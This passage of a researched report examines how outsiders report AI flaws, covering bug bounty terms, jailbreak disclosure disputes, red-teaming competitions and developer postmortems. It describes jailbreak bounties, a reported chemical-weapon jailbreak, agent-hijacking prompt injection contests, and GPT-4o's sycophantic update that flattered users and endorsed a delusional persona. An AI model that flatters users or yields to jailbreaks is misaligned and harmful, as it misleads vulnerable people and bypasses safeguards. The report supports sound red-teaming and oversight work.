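That promise applies only to researchers who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", act in good faith. The 2024 review criticised much the same condition, and it goes against HackerOne's guidance on safe harbours. However, Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its rules, and it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. OpenAI hosts its bounties on Bugcrowd and Google runs its own programme, so both would have to write an equivalent promise themselves.

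### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 accepts reports of some problems that are not conventional security flaws. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information (including information about its models' reasoning), and ways of evading account restrictions such as bans. If an agent's harmful action is not on OpenAI's list, the reporter must show that the harm is plausible and material.

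OpenAI's programme excludes general jailbreaks. Its examples are trivial ones that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for an unlisted flaw, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the company could take a discrete step to fix it. Many faults in a model's behaviour would not meet the second condition. For example, if a chatbot encourages someone's delusions over several weeks, the harm may be serious, but no single change will obviously prevent it.

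OpenAI handles jailbreaks for biological weapons separately. Under the original terms in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers could test GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. Starting from an empty chat, they had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000.

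In July OpenAI turned this into a continuing private programme, raised the reward to $50,000 and added its newer model, GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted. Keeping the programme open solved one problem, since a researcher who found a biological jailbreak after a temporary programme ended would have had nowhere to submit it for a reward.

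### Reasons for narrow rules, and objections to them

Developers have practical reasons to exclude jailbreaks from ordinary bounties, and Piao and colleagues collected several from the policies they read. Google notes that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excludes problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes problems that it cannot fix directly. Eight of the companies require more evidence of impact than a strange answer can provide. A bounty that paid for every jailbreak would also attract many reports, and curl's experience shows that too many reports can overwhelm a small team.

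Confidentiality has a stronger justification, because if someone publishes a working jailbreak for a biological or chemical weapon before the developer can block it, other people can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) accept this argument in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* but object to how long the secrecy lasts. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

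Anthropic reportedly forbids participants in its private programme for dangerous jailbreaks from revealing flaws without permission, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement is said to cover all prompts, findings and communications. A researcher who discovers that the same attack works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. For ordinary security flaws, however, Anthropic says in its public policy that it will never try to stop researchers from telling other organisations about similar problems.

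Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. This would address the main safety argument for secrecy while giving researchers some public credit.

Their other objection is that developers grade the reports themselves, often by standards that participants cannot see. A developer that advertises how well its models resist attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. The two critics want published criteria and an independent appeal. They find jailbreaks for a living and would benefit from both, but their point about the incentive still holds. In the earlier model of a reporter's decision, hidden grading lowers the reporter's estimate of the chance of a fix or a reward.

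The claim that people outside these private programmes have no safe route is slightly too strong. In its bounty policy, Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, although its page of voluntary commitments gives a different address for them. xAI, the developer of Grok, also lists an address for safety problems. Anthropic has since opened a public programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, after the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

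A reporting address is of limited use if nobody responds to the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automatic reply. As in CCDH's test of ChatGPT's reporting form, the sender could not tell whether anyone had read the report.

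Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's alternative to a jailbreak bounty, the feedback buttons inside its product. They could label an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to explain how they had produced it, and Google did not acknowledge the feedback. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If they are right, those examples are valuable and feedback buttons are a poor way to collect them.

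### Twelve reporting systems compared

For the FLARE-AI project, Longpre and colleagues compared the forms used in 12 reporting systems belonging to AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academic researchers. Security researchers tested early versions of the project's own form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

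Many of the AI flaw researchers did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT. These researchers look for flaws as part of their work, so ordinary users probably know even less.

The forms differed in what they offered reporters:

- Three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT's form and the AI Incident Database.
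- Nine allowed the reporter to disclose the flaw publicly.
- Eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations.

OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content offered none of the three, though its bug bounty on Bugcrowd allowed public disclosure and coordination.

Reporting forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Reporters wanted short forms, while the staff receiving the reports wanted more detail. Developers said they needed to know which version of a model someone had used, where the person was, and whether they had reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients considered this essential for deciding what to handle first.

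A short form is not always better for the reporter. Someone who fills in seven fields may have to answer further questions by email, or may see the report closed because staff could not reproduce the problem. The survey counted fields but did not measure how long people took to complete each form or compare how many gave up.

### One report for several recipients

The same team built a form meant to spare reporters from filling in all the others. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs anyone who answers yes to the last question to the authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Everyone else sees only the questions that apply to their case. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

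The system then turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients. A report about a particular model would go to its developer, and perhaps to other affected companies, a security coordinator and an incident database. The reporter can remove any of these recipients, or download the file and send it themselves. The system does not store reports by default.

When the project launched on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to Zhu and colleagues. For the others, the website produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. CERT is one of the organisations connected to the project, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

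This design partly follows Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which called for a centre that would pass standard reports to every affected company. Such a centre could also check a claim or press a slow company for an answer, which a form that only forwards reports cannot do. Sending a copy to CERT could still help a reporter who distrusts the developer, since an outside body would know that the report exists.

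### What happens to a reported conversation

Sending feedback on a chat gives the developer more rights over it. Under Anthropic's consumer terms from autumn 2025, the company normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. But if the user has rated an answer or sent a bug report, Anthropic keeps the related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic says it separates feedback from the user's ID before using it.

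ChatGPT users can tell OpenAI not to train on their conversations. But according to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, if these users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the company may train on the whole conversation. A user who reports a bad answer may think they are sending only that answer. OpenAI has a good reason to want the full text, because a fault may depend on something the user wrote 20 messages earlier.

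These terms could deter reports, although no study appears to have measured the effect. In the earlier model, a private report was worth 10 to a trusting user and a public post was worth 4. If having to share the conversation reduces the value of a private report to this user by more than 6, they would do better to post a cropped screenshot, which reveals only what they choose. If it reduces the value by more than 10, a user with no audience would say nothing.

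People with the most private conversations would have the strongest reason not to report. These include people who talk to a chatbot about an illness, a marriage or thoughts of suicide, where a dangerous answer could do serious harm. A developer could test this by letting a random half of its users send only the messages they select. If those users sent more reports about sensitive subjects than the other half, the current terms would be part of the reason people don't report. The developer could also check how many of the shorter reports lacked the information its staff needed.

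### From barriers to lost reports

An audit can establish that a form is hard to find or that a company may ban people who test its models, but not how many people gave up as a result, because those people leave no record in the documents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Comments like this show that at least some people see the NDA as a barrier, but nobody has counted how many capable testers feel the same.

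There is also evidence that written rules can make the deterrent effect look larger than it is. The 2024 review found that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, and cited more than a dozen published attacks on released models. Many researchers had evidently continued their work despite the terms, much as those in the NTIA survey mostly kept reporting despite their legal worries. The terms probably deter mainly people with more to lose, such as students or users whose business depends on one account.

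Many of the barriers have little to do with trust. In a hypothetical case, 100 researchers each find a flaw, but only 40 know where to report it, and 30 of those do so. If a scandal halves the share who are willing to report, the developer loses 15 reports. If it had told the other 60 about the channel before the scandal, it would have gained 45 at the original rate. The survey's finding about awareness suggests that some developers could gain more from publicising their channels than from repairing their reputation. A damaged reputation would still matter most among people who already know the channel, who are likely to be the experienced reporters.

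Measuring the lost reports would require counting reports before and after a rule change. The FLARE-AI team has left the study of FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research. HackerOne may be in a better position to study this, because it receives the reports and records changes to each programme's policy, including its safe harbour. It could compare valid reports per month at companies that adopted the AI safe harbour and at similar companies that did not. Some adopters will have raised their rewards or widened their scope at the same time, so the most useful comparison would use adopters that changed only their legal terms.

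## Participation in organised red teaming

AI developers publish more about organised red teaming, in which a company or conference sets a task and invites outsiders to attempt it, than about the reports people send them unprompted. These exercises show how much work people will do for a developer and on what terms, but they are weaker evidence of whether those people trust the developer.

### Thousands of hours for a few prizes

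In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, extra models that screen questions to Claude and its answers for dangerous information about weapons. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one technique that got detailed answers to all ten. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each, and none of them found one.

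On 3 February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, but two days later it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised, because it also rewarded the two who had passed without qualifying for either prize.

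Anthropic counted 339 participants in this challenge, including only people who had passed at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. In all, 13,960 people tried the system, spending more than 10,000 hours on it. The 339 were 2.4% of those who tried it but spent over a third of the hours, averaging 11 hours each, while everyone else averaged about half an hour. The prizes came to roughly $15 for each of the 3,700 hours, but the four winners received all of the money.

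Other competitions test several developers' models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a later competition on the same platform, which the security company Gray Swan runs, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. They shared $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

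The organisers of the later competition hid the models' names, so participants did not know whose product they were attacking. Someone who distrusted OpenAI could avoid helping it only by also refusing to help Anthropic, Google and the other developers, so turnout at such an event cannot measure trust in any one developer.

### Two exercises at DEF CON

DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming exercise in 2023 and a very different one in 2024. In 2023, people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (full list in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides by the organisers, reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702.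 The slides give an acceptance rate of 45%, but these counts work out to 42%. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500, so hardly anyone could have expected to be paid.

Participants chose unevenly among 21 tasks. They held 2,350 conversations trying to extract a hidden credit card number, but only 414 looking for harmful behaviour that appeared in other languages and not in English, and 191 examining whether a model overcorrected in its treatment of minority groups. Some tasks were probably easier or quicker than others, which may explain the difference. A developer that lets volunteers pick their own targets will learn much less about some risks than others.

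Participants in the 2024 exercise had to show that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, systematically behaved worse than its documentation claimed. In *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers and reviewers say that 495 participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Reviewers returned most of the reports at the first check, usually because the report gave only one example of a well-known type of failure.

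This frustrated people, including a security engineer who had submitted a series of single examples. During the first day, the reviewers added a $50 award for interesting single cases and kept the $500 award for systematic flaws. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so at the end of the day the reviewers stopped paying the smaller award for those. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several conversations with the reviewers he produced evidence of systematic failures, and he earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and would not have done the better work if the reviewers had kept paying for easy cases. He is only one person, but the small payments did not crowd out his motivation.

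The prize for best single report went to a participant who worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and had found that OLMo gave legal advice and summarised laws that did not exist. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the first version of the report contained eight prompts, and a reviewer replied that it had great potential but needed 20. The participant, who describes the motivation as "both monetary and interpersonal", wrote 12 more. The Allen Institute then changed OLMo's documentation to warn people against relying on the model for professional advice.

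Uzonyi's reviewers had also asked for more proof, but he had to guess what would satisfy them. At DEF CON, the reviewers sat in the corner of the room, and volunteers helped participants argue their case. McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed if staff had not been able to settle "trust and submission issues" with participants one by one, in person. A company that receives thousands of reports remotely would find this hard to reproduce. For online programmes, McGregor and colleagues recommend a report template, public examples of good reports and a filter based on each person's past success. The filter would save time but put newcomers at a disadvantage, much as Wikipedia's tools did.

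On the second day, the reviewers accepted only reports in English because they had struggled to judge answers in Japanese and Korean. A developer with users in many countries would miss faults under such a rule, even if those users were eager to report them.

### Why people do it

Between December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) reports that most of them did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many also worried about the harm the models could do if nobody tested them openly.

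Some interviewees had more practical reasons. A few were already professional red teamers, and one hoped someone would hire them to do it. Others liked the attention, including one whose post about a ChatGPT parody reached about 100,000 people. Interviewees were also careful about credit, and one insisted that most of the examples in a popular blog post had come from other people.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or evaluate collections of test prompts. Their reasons for doing this work included an interest in jailbreaks that people had posted online and a wish to fill technical or regulatory gaps. These are close to ordinary professional motives, and people who have them may keep testing a company's models whatever they think of the company.

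None of these motives requires trust in the developer, and distrust can itself be a motive. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees objected to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's confidence that he could control powerful AI, and wanted the public to see that the models "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Suspicion of the company led to more testing, but a private report to OpenAI would not have served this person's purpose.

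The researchers approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked them to suggest other participants. They would therefore have met few people who reported faults quietly, and nobody who had lost interest. Curiosity may also have been unusually strong in the first weeks of ChatGPT. After three years of new models, fewer people may find it fun to jailbreak one without pay.

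### Pay, credit and data

When a prize depends on passing a test, participants have to trust whoever runs the test. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that a fault in the interface of Anthropic's open challenge let some people, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, move up levels without breaking the model. Anthropic's automatic grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. The company later rechecked the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. It calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had been run again, and it published these figures along with the results.

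Anthropic also thanked the winners by name. Public credit has practical value because platforms such as Bugcrowd give people with a good record access to more programmes. McGregor and colleagues saw this reputation system motivate people at DEF CON. A tester whose contract forbids mentioning the work is paid but cannot build a reputation from it.

People disagree more about who should get the data. Gray Swan's 2026 competition produced 8,648 successful attacks, and its organisers published 95 of them, about 1%. All 95 worked against an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and failed against every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while government institutes in Britain and the United States received all the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues described the most widely effective attacks only in general terms, to prevent misuse.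 They published the testing software and offer to run the full set of attacks on other people's models on request.

This arrangement protects the public from a ready-made collection of attacks, but volunteers' work then goes mainly to the companies. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether the public in such exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". After interviewing 26 people and observing three public events, they criticise developers for inviting the public to test finished systems while giving it no say in how those systems are built. McGregor and colleagues would like a public database of flaws, like those for software vulnerabilities, but concede that it could guide attackers to unfixed flaws.

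A developer could meet part of this complaint, without publishing any working attack, by telling participants which of their findings led to a change. The Allen Institute did this at DEF CON by editing its documentation in public during the event. But *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found that companies were often vague about what they did to fix the problems testers uncovered.

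### The Sora leak

The best-known revolt by testers involved Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In 2024 OpenAI gave about 300 artists free early access to it. On 26 November some of them set up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone make videos with Sora through the testers' access. They did not release the model itself.

The group called itself PR Puppets and posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". Jake Elwes, Memo Akten and more than a dozen other artists and collectives signed it, along with anonymous testers. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces the text. The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but was using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They said hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company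 worth $150 billion, and only a few would win a screening of their films. They also said OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They had nothing against AI as an artistic tool, they wrote, and they recommended several open-source video generators.

Access stayed open for about three hours, during which visitors made 217 videos. According to Quartz, OpenAI then cut off Sora for all the artists in the programme, including those who had no part in the leak. Elwes writes that the leakers had knowingly given up their access and their place in any future OpenAI programme.

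OpenAI told Fortune that it had paused access to Sora while it investigated. "Participation is voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool," a spokesperson said (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). The company added that hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them through grants, events and other programmes. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that OpenAI required artists only to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. The artists had objected to working unpaid and to OpenAI's control over what they could show. They had not claimed that they were coerced, which is the charge OpenAI's statement answers.

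The leak's effect on safety testing is less clear. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published 13 days after the leak, describes a separate group of external red teamers in nine countries. They worked from September into December and tested more than 15,000 generations, so safety testing did not end with the leak. But OpenAI gives no weekly figures, so testing may have slowed after the leak.

The two programmes also overlapped. OpenAI drew the prompts for its internal safety evaluations from the data of early users such as the artists, the red teamers' attacks, and prompts written by GPT-4. The artists had made more than 500,000 requests over nine months. At a steady rate, losing the final 13 days would have meant about 24,000 fewer requests, or 5%. The immediate loss to safety testing was probably small, and most of the damage was to the artists' programme. OpenAI has not said whether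 people it invited to later tests were more likely to refuse.

The letter does not quite fit the earlier definition of trust, because the artists were angry that a rich company found their work useful but did not pay for it. They did not complain that OpenAI ignored or punished them, and feedback from at least some of them had led it to let paying users download videos without a visible watermark. A developer can fix every reported fault and still lose volunteers who think the exchange is unfair.

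### People missing from the counts

The main exercises measured participation in different ways, which makes it hard to say whether people have become more or less willing to help.

| Exercise | People counted | Effort recorded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | Three graphics processors |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | $7,400 paid |
| Anthropic's first classifier bounty | 183 "active" | Over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 |
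| Anthropic's open challenge, 2025 | 339 who passed a level | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid |
| Gray Swan's competition, reported in 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | $40,000 pool |

For its first bounty, Anthropic counted participants as active if they had made at least 15 queries and its classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The number of active participants could have been quite different under the rule it used for the open challenge.

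No row includes people who declined to take part. Organisers rarely publish how many people they invited, so an exercise with 200 participants looks the same whether they invited 250 people or 2,000. Inie and colleagues do give such a figure, though for interviews rather than testing. They approached 12 people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. If the researchers had counted only the people they interviewed, they would not have known how under-represented this group was.

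Participation totals can also hide the loss of the most valuable participants. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked, with tiny changes, across several models and at least three different scenarios. In four of those families, every example came from a single participant, a different person for each family. If those four people had not taken part, the number of participants would have fallen only from 464 to 460, but the organisers might have missed four of their five most general findings. Someone else might have found the same attacks, especially with the prizes still unclaimed.

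Prize money makes turnout even harder to interpret, because it can attract people who trust the organiser only to pay them. Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 to $25,000 for a second classifier bounty in May 2025, and OpenAI later doubled its reward for biological jailbreaks to $50,000. Companies may raise prizes because their safeguards have become harder to break, other companies are competing for the same testers, or fewer people will do the work for the old reward. If a company lost half its testers after a scandal and replaced them by doubling the prize, its participation figures would stay the same.

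Companies with invitation-only programmes have better evidence than they publish. Anthropic (2025) began its second bounty with researchers from the first, and moved participants into a continuing programme when the second ended. It therefore knows how many former testers accepted a new invitation and how many did not reply. Comparing the share who accepted before and after a controversy, with the reward and the task unchanged, would show far more about trust than another count of hours spent testing.

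## Developers' own postmortems of faults that users reported

Participation figures show how much work outsiders will do for a developer, but not whether its own staff would have found the same faults. Postmortems, the accounts companies publish after something goes wrong, are better evidence of that. One from OpenAI and two from Anthropic describe seven changes that made a model or product worse, along with the internal checks that failed to stop them.

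### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Users complained almost immediately. VentureBeat (2025) collected examples. In one, an account that often criticises AI companies posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because of imagined radio signals, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version,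 which took about a day.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests it had to pass before launch measured sycophancy. It had also done well in A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of a small share of users given a new version with that of everyone else. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision the company later called wrong.

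OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but an outside investigation suggests that staff gave a more specific warning than OpenAI described. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If those employees are right, OpenAI's staff found the fault before its users did, and the company overruled them.

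The rollback was also only a partial fix. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and Altman's post had called "the last couple of" updates sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but did not trace each case to a particular version. After users complained loudly about absurd flattery, OpenAI removed the most absurd version. Milder flattery drew fewer complaints, and some users liked GPT-4o's warmth enough to protest when OpenAI later removed the model.

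### Why a rating is not a report

OpenAI traced the fault partly to user feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

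*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed data in which people chose between answers, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. Sycophancy can therefore make people trust a chatbot more, so the people it affects have little reason to report it.

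A developer can see a possible problem in a message that its sender meant as praise. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The senders were delighted, and if they had pressed thumbs-up instead, the training process would have treated those conversations as successes and produced more like them. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told reporters that this was how the company first noticed the new behaviour.

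Lost trust would also affect written reports and ratings differently. A developer loses information when people stop writing reports, but if it trains on ratings, losing those of dissatisfied people may also push its model further in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 people rate flattering answers, and 80 like them while 20 do not. If half of those 20 decide that rating is pointless and stop, approval rises from 80% to 89% even though the model has not changed.

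### Anthropic's three faults in summer 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, describes three separate server faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, one fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version with a longer memory. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

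The second fault began on 25 August and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third began around the same time. A model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and this fault sometimes removed the most likely one. Anthropic began fixing the faults between 2 and 4 September and finished on 18 September.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, especially those that users had not sent as feedback. Bug reports therefore gave engineers failing conversations they might otherwise never have seen.

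Feedbagel's *Anthropic Postmortem* quotes Anthropic as saying that the first complaints were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", and that it opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users normally send 1,000 complaints a day, and chance moves the total up or down by about 30. A fault that triples the rate of complaints about the requests it affects would add only 16 complaints a day if it affected 0.8% of requests, too few to notice, but 320 if it affected 16%. A single report with a screenshot of Thai characters in an English answer, however, would be strange enough to investigate on the first day.

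Detailed reports could still mislead. The fault that removed likely words was intermittent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A reviewer who tried the prompt only once might have closed the report as "not reproducible", as Uzonyi's reviewer did at OpenAI. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to match them with recent changes to its servers, and staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

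On 9 September Anthropic told users on its status page that it had opened an incident the week before and resolved two faults, and thanked them for "detailed community reports" that had helped it find the faults (Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025)). Eight days later it published the postmortem and promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests of the live service and better tools for investigating user reports. On Hacker News, the programmer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of basic automated tests for the code involved (InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)). Users' reports had partly made up for tests that Anthropic could have run itself.

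### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next faults were in Claude Code, the program around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes them to three changes.

| What Anthropic changed | Time live | Checks before release | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" | 34 days, from 4 March | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Claude seemed less intelligent |
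| Cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 15 days, from 26 March | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, use by staff | A bug cleared the reasoning again on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions | 4 days, from 16 April | Several weeks of internal testing | Worse code |

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug harder to find, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Many staff were also using a test version of the program, and Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the public one. After it began looking for this bug, the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

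In the postmortem, Anthropic thanked people who had used the program's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online, writing that they "are the ones who ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". It did not say which reports led to which fix.

Better tools might have caught some of these faults without users. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty idle-session change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. A broader set of evaluations also showed that the word limit had caused a 3% drop on one test. But no code reviewer would have flagged the cut in default reasoning, because Anthropic made it deliberately. The company knew answers would get slightly worse but misjudged how much customers would mind.

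### Laurenzo's analysis

The best-known public report came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She filed it on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April, and it drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Its analysis covered 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs of one heavy user, benvanik (2026), who explains this in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

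The logs showed Claude doing less research before making edits. It read 6.6 files per edit until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

Anthropic's postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had become worse, which was the main complaint, and that the default amount of reasoning had fallen in March. The idle-session bug could explain some of the strange behaviour, but it began only six days before the logs ended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the report match the three causes closely. At most two of the causes can match, because Anthropic introduced the third, the word limit, two weeks after Laurenzo posted.

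The postmortem also doesn't explain why the decline began so early. Claude's reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, and to 1.6 by the last week of the logs. About two thirds of the drop came before the first change Anthropic listed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, suggested a reason in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the report: on 9 February Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which by default decides how long to reason.

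Two of the analysis's other claims remain unconfirmed. It linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this changed only the display, and that the analysis might have counted hidden reasoning as missing. His explanation fits March better than February, when the reasoning was still in the logs but already getting shorter. The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. The company denies degrading its models to cope with demand, and the analysis's hourly figures showed no clear pattern.

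The user who supplied the logs was also changing how they worked. In February they ran one to three sessions at once, and by early March five to ten or more, across ten projects. A commenter suggested that so many agents had produced code too tangled for any model to handle. The report's most striking count is also weak evidence. A script for catching Claude's excuses for stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user had written it in response to those excuses.

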